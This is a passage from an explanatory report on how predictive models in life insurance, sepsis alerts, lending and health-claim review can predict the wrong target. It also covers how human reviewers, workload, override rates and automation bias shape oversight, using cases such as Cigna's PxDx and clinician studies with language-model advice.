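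Suppose the invented life insurer does the same. Its underwriters have always put people with well-controlled diabetes in a class that assumes twice the standard death rate, but these people die at 1.2 times the standard rate. The model learns to assign them to the same class. Its prediction error for such an applicant is zero, but the target gap is 0.8 times the standard rate, so she pays too much. The insurer may still be satisfied with the model because it agrees with the underwriters 95% of the time.

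An insurer could find this fault by comparing actual deaths with the number its prices assume. Suppose 10,000 customers with controlled diabetes bought policies at least five years ago. Their risk class assumes 100 deaths within five years, compared with 50 at the standard rate. If only 60 died, the insurer's prices assumed far too many deaths. Before launching the model, the insurer can run the same comparison by having the model classify old applications and then counting the deaths in each class. The groups need to be large enough, since 6 deaths instead of an expected 10 could easily be chance. The insurer must also look for deaths among people it turned away, perhaps in public records, because its own files don't show what happened to them afterward.

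A company with enough historical data can train a model on deaths. MassMutual, another American insurer, built a mortality score from data on its past applicants, and its staff reported in 2019 that the score did 6% better than traditional underwriting, measured by claims.

The same mistake has occurred in other kinds of selection, such as medical school admissions. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* describes the case of St George's Medical School in London, which used an algorithm trained on earlier admissions decisions. The algorithm learned to screen out women and members of racial minorities. The more closely such a model reproduces past decisions, the higher it scores when tested against them.

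In the paper, Amanda Coston proposes a test for cases where nobody can observe the construct. An analyst measures how well a finished model's score predicts several reasonable proxies and an impermissible one. Before comparing the errors, the analyst recalibrates the score separately for each outcome so that common and rare outcomes can be compared fairly. The model passes only if it predicts the reasonable proxies significantly better than the impermissible one.

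Coston tried this test on a model that used law school applicants' test scores and college grades to predict their first-year grades. The model passed for gender but not for race. A version designed to hide race from the model didn't pass either, although it had looked acceptable on simple correlations. Not passing is inconclusive because there may be too little data, and 93% of the people in this dataset were white. But if a model still doesn't pass with more data, Coston advises reconsidering the problem definition before adjusting the model.

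A better label doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses how a model's score changes when an application appears to come from a man instead of a woman, assuming the model perfectly predicts a biased label. Part of the change depends on how much the label favours men and how clearly the application reveals the applicant's sex. Another part would remain even if the developers had trained the model on the true outcome.

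Copying underwriters is correct only when the insurer just wants to apply its existing rules faster, because the underwriter's decision is then what the model is meant to predict. In that case, the sponsor should avoid claiming that the model predicts mortality.

### Sepsis alerts and the doctor's suspicion

Doctors have no single conclusive test for sepsis. A hospital record typically shows sepsis because someone suspected an infection, sent blood for culture, prescribed antibiotics or entered a diagnosis for the bill. A model trained on these records learns partly about sepsis and partly about when doctors suspect it.

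In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 develop sepsis. Staff recognise 80 cases and miss 20, which they record as something else. The model raises an alert for 72 of the 80 recorded cases, so the hospital reports that the model catches 90% of sepsis cases. But for 60 of those 72 patients, the alert comes after a doctor has ordered a blood culture, and that order is one of the model's inputs. The model therefore gives staff early warning of only 12 recorded cases. If it also raises alerts for some of the 20 patients staff missed, the hospital counts those as false alarms.

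The best-known real example is a sepsis model from Epic, which makes electronic health record systems. Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021. They measured an AU-ROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whose antibiotics came late, or 7% of all sepsis patients.

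Much of that is ordinary prediction error, and an ordinary test at a new hospital found it. Kamran and colleagues, writing in NEJM AI in 2024, examined the timing of the Epic model's scores. They measured an AU-ROC of 0.62 using scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. Some of those scores came after staff had begun to suspect sepsis, and when the researchers excluded them, the AU-ROC fell to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

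STAT News reported in 2022 that Epic had changed the model's definition of when sepsis begins and now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients. Local training should reduce errors caused by differences between hospitals. It may do little to reduce the model's reliance on doctors' suspicion of sepsis, because a hospital's own records also depend on what its doctors noticed.

A hospital can check any version of the model by discarding every score from after the first culture or antibiotic order and measuring the accuracy of the rest. This still leaves out patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis. To find them, doctors who have not seen the scores would need to review a random sample of records, including those of patients without a sepsis diagnosis. The review takes time and the doctors will sometimes disagree, but it is the only one of these checks that can find missed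 cases.

### Loans that the bank never made

A bank only learns whether people repay if it lends to them, so its developers train and test a credit model on approved applicants. The bank then uses the model on everyone who applies.

Suppose 1,000 people with no credit history applied to the invented bank for car loans. Credit officers interviewed them and approved 200 who had steady jobs and savings, but did not record these reasons. Of the 200, 5% fell 90 days behind. If the bank had lent to the other 800, 20% of them would have fallen that far behind. The model therefore predicts a 5% risk for applicants with no credit history, and the bank starts to approve them all instantly.

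On past loans, the model's predicted rate matches the actual rate of 5%. For all 1,000 applicants the true rate is 17%, since 10 of the first group and 160 of the second would fall behind. The target is the same in both groups, but the developers missed that "arrears among people we approved" differs from "arrears among people who apply", which creates a target gap of 12 percentage points. Statistical corrections exist, but as with the hospital patients described earlier, they require the recorded characteristics to account for who was approved. Here they don't, because the officers did not share their reasons.

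The bank could find out by approving a random sample of 200 applicants with no credit history, whatever the officer thought. The model would predict that about 10 of them would fall behind, but the actual number would probably be about 34. The experiment would cost money, so the bank might cap the size of the loans. It could also buy credit bureau data on how the people it refused repaid other lenders. This is cheaper but less reliable, because the other loans may have had different terms, and people whom every lender refused won't appear in the data.

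Mistaken approvals eventually show up as losses, but mistaken refusals don't show up at all. If the model wrongly rates a group of reliable people as high risk, the bank lends to none of them and so never collects the repayment data that would reveal the error. The most direct way for the bank to discover it is to lend to a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse.

Even with a complete record of repayments, it would still be unclear what arrears measure. Obermeyer and colleagues mention credit scoring as another field with label bias, because the outcomes it predicts relate to income and so reflect inequalities in jobs and pay. A bank that only wants to avoid losses may accept that, but it is a larger problem if the bank says it measures how responsible its customers are.

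### Predictions that make themselves come true

In the cases so far, the developers chose a poor target. A good target can also become a poor one once people act on the predictions.

Suppose a health insurer wants to know how long patients need to stay in a nursing home after a broken hip. In the past, patients stayed until they could manage safely at home, so length of stay was a fair measure of need. One group of 100 patients needs 20 days on average, but a poor model predicts 14.

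The insurer starts ending payment on the predicted day. Eighty patients go home after 14 days because they can't afford to stay, and the other twenty pay for themselves and stay 20 days on average. The average stay is now 15.2 days. The table shows these figures in the equation.

| | Before the insurer uses the model | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted stay | 14 days | 14 days |
| Average actual stay | 20 days | 15.2 days |
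| Average need | 20 days | 20 days |
| Prediction error | −6 days | −1.2 days |
| Target gap | 0 days | −4.8 days |
| Total error | −6 days | −6 days |

The model has not changed and is as wrong as before. But the prediction error has fallen by four-fifths, so someone who monitors accuracy after launch will report an improvement. If the developers retrain the model on the new data, it will predict that such patients need about 15 days. Families of American patients are suing insurers over nH Predict, a real model that predicts lengths of stay.

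The same thing can happen in lending and in hospitals. A bank that charges risky borrowers more interest makes their payments harder to meet, and some will fall behind because of the higher rate. If doctors stop intensive treatment for patients whom a model expects to die, those patients will die, including any who might have lived with treatment. Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome, as with the rescued ward patient, who then counts as a false alarm.

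To detect the fault, the insurer needs outcomes for people whose treatment did not depend on the prediction. The easiest source is records from before the launch, so the insurer should keep them and test each new version against them. These records become less useful as treatments change. A better test is to pay for some randomly chosen patients to stay as long as their doctors recommend. In this example, they would stay for 20 days on average, and the insurer would see the six-day error again. It could also compare how often patients fall or return to hospital after going home. If this happens more often to those who left on day 14 than to the randomly chosen group, the shorter stay did not mean they needed less care.

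## What human reviewers see and can change in underwriting, care and lending

Once a model is in use, the mistakes that case reviewers can catch in its outputs depend on which cases the system sends them, what it shows them and which parts of the decision it leaves open.

### An application for life insurance

Suppose the 45-year-old woman who wants a twenty-year policy has an inherited kidney disease that rarely kills within five years but may well kill within twenty. The insurer's model receives her age, application answers and prescription history, and correctly predicts a low risk of death within five years. The system then accepts her at the standard price within minutes, without an underwriter opening her file.

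An experienced underwriter would probably have questioned the application because of the kidney disease. But this insurer sends its underwriters only the applications with high scores, and a model with a five-year target errs mainly by giving low scores to people with slowly progressing diseases. The underwriters therefore don't see most of the errors this target causes. The insurer could also send them a random sample of the automatic acceptances, say one in fifty, and hide each score until the underwriter has chosen a risk class.

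If her score had been high, an underwriter would have seen the application, her doctor's report, the score and perhaps the factors that raised it most. He could have asked for a medical examination, moved her to another risk class or turned her down, but he could not have changed the five-year target or the threshold. The system would have recorded his name, the final risk class and a reason from a menu, so an investigator would know who made the decision if she died early. The file for an automatic acceptance contains no name, so the investigator has to think to ask who approved the rule.

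### Claims review at Cigna

Health insurers also review claims, which are requests to pay for care. In 2023, ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system that the American insurer Cigna uses to check some bills after treatment. The software compares the codes on a doctor's bill with Cigna's list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure. It doesn't predict anything. Cigna pays the claim if the codes match the list and otherwise sends it to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs, who signs the denial.

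Former employees said that medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one of them said, adding that denying 50 claims took about ten seconds. According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had handled.

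In its public reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple matching software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that patients have already been treated when PxDx checks a claim, and that most pay nothing extra if the claim is denied because doctors in its network should not bill them for it. In a longer statement, Cigna added that it pays 94% of these claims automatically, that medical directors review the mismatches, and that they have no incentive to deny claims. When ProPublica asked whether PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them, the company called that description "incorrect" but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

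Much of this dispute is about which question the medical director is answering. A second per claim is enough to confirm that two codes match, which the software has already checked, but not to judge whether the patient needed the test. Cigna's denial letter to Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland patient, was about need. It said his $350 vitamin D test was not "medically necessary", although the test had found a deficiency. On appeal, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, but a deficiency can't be documented without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

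Cigna decided thousands of such cases at once when it chose what to put on the list. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage that it had been paying for without review. Cigna estimated in a presentation that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. It acknowledged "a negative customer experience" in the same presentation, but went on to add the test.

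Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) noted that the chair of a congressional committee had by then written to the company about the high rate of successful appeals against decisions made with its PxDx software. Cigna argued in court that because its doctors use the software, it keeps its promise that a medical director decides what is medically necessary. Judge Dale Drozd disagreed on March 31, 2025. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) quotes his objection to letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". Drozd allowed a claim for breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to run a plan in its members' interest) and some claims of unfair competition. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but let the plaintiffs try again.

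He also removed three plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is still named, because a Cigna medical officer had stated under oath that PxDx never handled their claims. Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that the three had no evidence to the contrary. Patients rarely know what software an insurer used, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* describes proving it as a general difficulty in such lawsuits.

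The judge ruled only on whether the allegations, if true, would support a case. Cigna has since handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that both sides filed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. The lawyers are also sharing witnesses with a similar lawsuit in Connecticut. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on October 30, 2026, to represent a class of 3 million people. The two sides proposed that written arguments on that request run until March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Cigna's doctors worked as the former employees describe.

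### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, prohibits software tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024, online archive copy). Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may do that, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. The law applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its software is not AI. It also applies to reviews after treatment. When an insurer denies a request, it must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible.

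Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on AI in health insurance decisions in 2025, and more states followed in 2026. The table draws on two legal summaries, Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* and National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). It also uses statute text from the Arizona Legislature and, for Colorado, a press release by the bill's sponsors on EIN Presswire.

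| State | Timing | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | In force after June 30, 2026 | A medical director reviews each denial of prior authorization individually and uses independent medical judgement |
| Indiana | Enacted March 2026 | An employee or contractor reads the medical record before the insurer downcodes a claim (pays it as a cheaper service) on the basis of an automated tool alone |
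| Alabama | Enacted April 2026 | A health professional weighs any AI recommendation against the patient's circumstances and the treating doctor's advice |
| Colorado | Signed 2026 | A qualified person makes the final decision when AI recommends a denial |
| Washington | In force June 11, 2026 | A licensed professional considers the doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the patient's circumstances |
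| Iowa | In force July 1, 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the denial, and AI may not be its sole basis |
| Georgia | In force January 1, 2027 | A clinical peer takes part in the review, and AI may not supersede that peer's judgement |
| Utah | In force January 1, 2027 | The reviewer uses independent medical judgement and does not rely solely on any other source |

An insurer could satisfy a bare duty to "review" with a click, but would have a harder time passing off a click as independent medical judgement. A bill pending in Oklahoma in July 2026 required a qualified person to review each decision but did not require independent judgement, so the reviewer could simply follow the AI. SB 1120 sets no minimum time per case, and neither legal summary mentions a minimum in any other state. Washington's insurers must report the percentage of prior authorization denials that AI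 aided, which will show how common the practice is but not how carefully people review the cases. State insurance laws generally do not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves.

These laws mostly govern individual decisions. SB 1120 comes closest to addressing what question a tool should answer. It requires that the tool's criteria be consistent with clinical principles, that the tool not rely solely on group data, and that regulators be able to inspect it. Inspectors could use that access to check what a tool predicts. The law also requires insurers to review their tools periodically "to maximize accuracy and reliability", but such reviews can miss that a tool is predicting the wrong thing.

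### Alerts, images and advice in hospitals

On the ward, the deterioration model receives each patient's pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and other measurements. When an alert appears, the nurse sees the patient's name, a percentage and perhaps the readings behind it. She can call the doctor or dismiss the alert with a reason. She can't record that an early visit would help this patient, because the system has no field for that. The system records the alert, her response and the time of each.

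If a nurse dismisses an alert and the patient then collapses, the log records the warning and who ignored it, but it has no entry if the model never raised an alert. A nurse who understands this will call the doctor more often than she thinks necessary, and the doctor will learn to take her calls less seriously. Kandikatla and Radeljić pass on a warning that people in the loop in such arrangements can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures that began in an opaque system.

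The software's influence is easier to measure with medical images, because a radiologist can record her own opinion before she sees the software's. Suppose she records "no cancer", the software then marks a spot, and she looks again and orders a biopsy. The hospital has her first reading, the software's reading and her final decision, so it can count how often the software changed her mind and check whether the change was right. If she sees the mark from the start, the hospital has only the software's reading and her final decision. These may agree 97% of the time because both are good or because she follows the marks, and the hospital can't tell which from these records. Reading the scan without the software first takes longer, though, and a radiologist who has already recorded an opinion may be slow to change it when the software is correct.

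She can't see what the software was trained on in either arrangement. Its developers may have used biopsy results or earlier radiologists' reports, and the mark on the screen looks the same either way. A hospital that replaces one of two human readers with software should find out which they used, because software trained on radiologists' reports may miss the same things radiologists do.

A triage model ranks patients, and staff start at the top of the list. A doctor can move a patient up, but only one she has noticed. If she has time for only twenty patients, the one in fortieth place gets no decision, so she has nothing to override.

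A doctor who consults a language model writes at least part of the question herself. She can form an opinion before asking, or ask first to save time, and the hospital may have no record of which she did. She can also rewrite the whole answer. Her edits are the closest equivalent to overrides, but a hospital that keeps only the final note can't count them. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), California's governor signed a law in September 2026, AB 1979, that requires licensed professionals to keep their independent judgement when AI informs care. A hospital will struggle to show that its staff meet this duty unless it records what they thought before they saw the AI's advice.

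### A car loan and a suspicious payment

A man applying for a car loan has a predicted 7% risk of falling 90 days behind on payments. His bank refers applications with a predicted risk between 4% and 12% to a credit officer, so an officer reviews his. The model used his application and credit history. The officer sees both, along with the score, the main factors behind it and his bank statements. She can approve the loan, refuse it, lend less or ask for a larger deposit. She notices that he has held the same job for nine years, approves the loan and picks "stable employment" from a menu of reason codes.

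The model made no recommendation in his case, so her decision is not an override. Overrides happen outside the band. In a low-side override, an officer lends to someone whose score fails, and in a high-side override, she refuses someone whose score passes. A bank can require a reason code and a manager's signature for each, which makes overrides easy to count. The codes are less useful for recording unexpected reasons. An officer who thinks that arrears within two years is the wrong thing to predict will find no code for that, and will probably pick "other".

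No reviewer sees an application that the system refuses automatically unless the applicant complains. American lenders must tell refused applicants the main reasons, such as a short credit history. These reasons describe the model's inputs, not what it predicts, so the applicant is in no better position than the loan officer to question whether the model predicts the right thing.

Banks also use software to flag payments that may involve fraud or money laundering. An analyst looks at the customer's account and either clears the alert or passes it to investigators, but can't see the payments that the software didn't flag. A bank that reports suspected money laundering to the authorities may never learn whether a crime took place, so developers are likely to train the next model on analysts' decisions. If analysts cleared alerts in a hurry, the model will be trained to clear similar ones.

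### What happens when the number of cases triples

Suppose a firm refers 1,000 cases a day and each takes six minutes. That is 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. Twenty reviewers who each spend five hours a day on files can just manage it. Then the firm takes on more business and the number of referred cases rises to 3,000, which needs 300 hours. The manager has these choices:

| Choice | Time per case | Effect each day | What the firm can still claim |
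|---|---|---|---|
| Hire 40 more reviewers | 6 minutes | Reviewers read all 3,000 cases | Full review |
| Work faster | 2 minutes | Reviewers glance at all 3,000 | Full review |
| Check a sample | 6 minutes | 2,000 cases go through unread | Review of one case in three |
| Let the queue grow | 6 minutes | 2,000 more cases wait | Full review, eventually |
| Narrow the referral band | 6 minutes | The system decides 2,000 more cases by itself | Review of every referred case |

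Working faster is the easiest choice to hide. If reading a file takes four minutes and thinking about it takes two, a reviewer with only two minutes can read half the file or look at the score. Letting the queue grow is hard to hide, since after five days 10,000 people are waiting. Narrowing the band changes how a prediction leads to a decision, which is part of the problem definition. But it can look like a routine adjustment, and a manager can make it without telling the validator.

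Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes an insurer that goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 with the same review team and cuts its sample from 10% to 5%. The numbers are illustrative, and the article promotes its author's own management framework. The example may also understate the drop in coverage, because a team that can check 100 decisions a week covers only 2% of 5,000.

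Cigna's reported 300,000 denials, at 1.2 seconds each, took 100 hours in total. At six minutes each, they would have taken 30,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working five hours a day for two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, and he is surely right. Before PxDx, Cigna often paid small claims without a review, because processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars. A law that makes every denial slow again may therefore lead insurers to pay more small claims rather than hire more doctors.

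### What override rates and time per case reveal

Firms that want to prove their reviewers are awake often report an override rate, the share of the model's recommendations that reviewers change. It is cheap to collect and hard to interpret. Imagine two teams that each review 1,000 recommendations and change 20 of them:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Recommendations changed | 20 | 20 |
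| Changes that fixed an error | 20 | 10 |
| Changes that spoiled a correct answer | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 100 |

Both teams have an override rate of 2%, but Team A caught every error and Team B caught none. A high rate is no easier to interpret. If reviewers change 30% of recommendations, the model may be poor, the reviewers may be stubborn, or the firm may have given reviewers and developers different instructions.

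A firm needs the "wrong recommendations" row to find out which team it has, and the override log doesn't contain it. The firm could give a sample of cases to other reviewers who cannot see the model's output, or slip in test cases with recommendations it already knows are wrong. Either way, someone has to decide what counts as wrong. If the firm judges life insurance decisions by deaths within five years, the case of the woman with kidney disease counts as a success.

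The override rate also depends on whether reviewers are penalized for overriding the model. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the company behind nH Predict set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Under such a rule, a low override rate mainly measures how closely staff follow the target.

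Appeals are a kind of override from outside, and they leave a similar gap because they test only the denials that patients contest. According to the newsletter, private Medicare plans, which cover older Americans, issued 3.2 million denials in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of them, and the plans reversed more than 80% of those. That is roughly 310,000 reversals, or just under a tenth of all denials. The reversal rate doesn't show how many of all denials were mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some win by sending documents that the first reviewer never had. The 88% that patients didn't appeal may also include mistakes. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial.

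Short review times are more informative than long ones. Nobody reads a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so an average that low rules out a real review of most files. A long time may only mean that the reviewer was waiting for a page to load or typing up a decision she made at once. Averages also hide the spread. If a reviewer spends ten seconds on each of 95 cases and ten minutes on each of five others, the average is about 40 seconds, though no case took close to that long. A firm should compare the whole distribution of times with how long the files take to read.

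### What reviewers are rarely told

A reviewer's screen typically displays a score or recommendation and perhaps some reasons for it. It rarely includes:

- how the developers defined the target variable, and which targets they rejected
- which people the training data left out, such as applicants whom the bank refused
- which cases the system decides without sending them to anyone
- what later happened to the people whose cases the reviewer decided
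- when somebody last changed the model, the threshold or the prompt

The definition of the target matters most, because a reviewer needs it to interpret the score. A nurse who has seen only the label "deterioration risk" may reasonably think that no alert means her patients are well, unless she knows that the alert predicts transfer to intensive care.

American lawmakers have paid more attention to informing people other than the reviewers. The state laws described above variously require insurers to tell patients, treating doctors, regulators or the public that they use AI. SB 1120 also requires insurers to describe the use and oversight of their tools in written policies, which a medical director could look up, but the policies don't have to state what a tool predicts. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring that human overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand the systems'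 limitations. Even without a legal requirement, an insurer could put a label next to the score that reads "Risk of death within five years. Does not cover years 6 to 20."

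## Automation bias: how often reviewers accept wrong advice

A reviewer who knows exactly what a score means can still accept a wrong one. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving professionals a mix of right and wrong advice and recording how they respond. The rates range from less than 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent. Some of this variation comes from differences between jobs, but much of it comes from researchers counting different things.

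### Commission, omission and distrust

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice. For example, a doctor might start unnecessary treatment because the ward model raised a false alert. A reviewer makes an error of omission when she misses something because the system didn't flag it, as when a nurse overlooks signs that a patient is getting worse because no alert appeared.

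A reviewer who agrees with a wrong output might have made the same mistake alone. The strictest measure therefore counts only cases in which someone judged correctly without the software and then changed to its wrong answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) call this accepting a "negative consultation" in *Stuck on Suggestions*.

Reviewers also reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, describes a late 2023 study in which 50 American doctors were given up to six written cases to diagnose. Half the doctors could use a language model as well as their usual reference sources. Those with the model scored 76%, against 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Doctors who had the model may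 have gained so little from it because they distrusted its answers or asked it poor questions.

The same reviewer can make all of these mistakes. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may reduce errors of commission, where they follow wrong advice, but also lead them to reject more good advice.

### Why reviewers accept wrong advice

Workload is a plausible cause of automation bias, because checking advice takes much longer than following it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, links automation bias to how hard the advice is to verify. The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI estimate after a two-week break. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. With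 the limit, the experts abandoned correct judgements no more often than without it, but they relied more on the AI and made larger errors when it misled them.

Reviewers also learn to trust a system that is usually right. If a model is correct in 95 cases out of 100, a reviewer who checks every case will find nothing wrong 95 times and may reasonably conclude that checking is a poor use of her time. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI gets better, so a better algorithm can lead to worse joint decisions than a mediocre one.

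Shared responsibility also contributes to automation bias. Developers expect the reviewer to catch the model's mistakes, while the reviewer assumes that the developers tested the model. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes this among radiologists in Munich who used commercial software to look for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Many of them trusted that the maker had tuned the software to miss very little, so they worried little about missed aneurysms.

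Two of the same radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a software finding even if they doubted it, because of the legal risk of ignoring it. This has little to do with trust in the software, and better training or a clearer screen won't change it much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise lists accountability, along with the task and the interface, among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation bias is.

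### Doctors who consult a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All of the doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received the recommendations unaltered, while the other received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations.

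Three doctors graded the participating doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and the group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

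These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the doctors did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap on the flawed cases was about 23 points.

Automation bias may not explain the whole gap. The comparison group received correct advice, and no group worked without advice, so part of the gap may come from doctors who would have missed the diagnosis on their own and didn't get the help the comparison group got. The trial also can't show that the 20-hour training course was useless, because every doctor took it, but it does show that these doctors were still far from immune to wrong advice afterward.

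Other researchers have also measured how people perform without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the level people reached without AI. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) found a more ambiguous result in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with an AI assistant that displayed possible diagnoses. The assistant also ran hidden during the other consultations, so the researchers could count how often doctors made the same mistakes as the assistant without seeing its suggestions.

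When the assistant was wrong, doctors agreed with it 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Most of the agreement when they saw the suggestion would probably have happened anyway, so 55.8% is probably too high an estimate of how often they accepted wrong advice. The 17-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), and the study was too small to rule out either no effect or a large one.

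Doctors who could see the assistant's output were also more likely to include a correct diagnosis among their top three, doing so in 74.6% of consultations compared with 62.3% for those who couldn't. The unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up, which makes the assistant look better than it would in a normal clinic. One of the study's three authors works for the assistant's maker.

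### Radiologists and pathologists

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They believed that a new AI product had suggested the ratings on their screens. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

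Mammogram-reading software that was wrong 30% of the time would be hard to sell, so these numbers should not be expected in a clinic. As in the language model trial, the comparison is with radiologists who received correct advice, not with radiologists working alone. Some of the effect may also have little to do with the advice coming from a machine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older experiment by Gaube and colleagues, in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI.

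Kim and colleagues had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans using real software and again without it, at least four weeks apart. On half of the scans, the software had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The three least experienced readers were certain that these spots were harmless in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the software, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both times.

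Experience seems to have protected people better here than in the mammogram experiment, although each group had only three readers. One possible reason is that an expert can recognise a marked spot as a harmless loop in a vessel, but is more easily swayed when choosing between neighbouring grades on a scale. The software also helped the beginners, raising the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%.

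The researchers chose the scans to study false alarms, so their experiment reveals little about omission. Older studies of computer-aided detection provide some of the missing evidence. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, incorrect prompts made readers miss cancers that they had found without the software.

In pathology, the rates look much lower. Rosbach and colleagues report that wrong AI estimates overturned correct judgements about 7% of the time, close to the 6% to 11% that an older review found in several other medical fields. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), in which developers tested their own model, shows how much the rate depends on which cases are counted. Pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with the model's help, and the model was wrong in 120 of them. In 93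 of those 120, the pathologist made the same wrong diagnosis as the model. But in 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model, so only 12 changed from right to wrong.

| What someone might count | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice spoiled the diagnosis, out of all assisted diagnoses | 12 ÷ 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Wrong advice spoiled the diagnosis, out of cases with wrong advice | 12 ÷ 120 | 10% |
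| Wrong advice spoiled the diagnosis, out of cases with wrong advice where the pathologist alone was right | 12 ÷ 39 at most | At least 31% |
| The diagnosis matched the wrong advice, out of cases with wrong advice | 93 ÷ 120 | 78% |

The 39 is an upper limit because it assumes that the pathologist had been right when working alone in all 27 cases where the two disagreed. A vendor could truthfully quote the first rate, and a critic the last. The third is the most useful for a hospital that wants to know whether its pathologists can resist a wrong answer, although it rests on very few cases. The hospital should also consider the benefits, since the model turned 477 wrong diagnoses into right ones and only 32 diagnoses got worse for any reason.

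All of these rates treat advice as something a person accepts or rejects. Many judgements in insurance and lending are amounts, such as a price or the size of a loan, and wrong advice can pull an amount part of the way. Researchers measure the pull with the weight of advice. If I is a person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate, then

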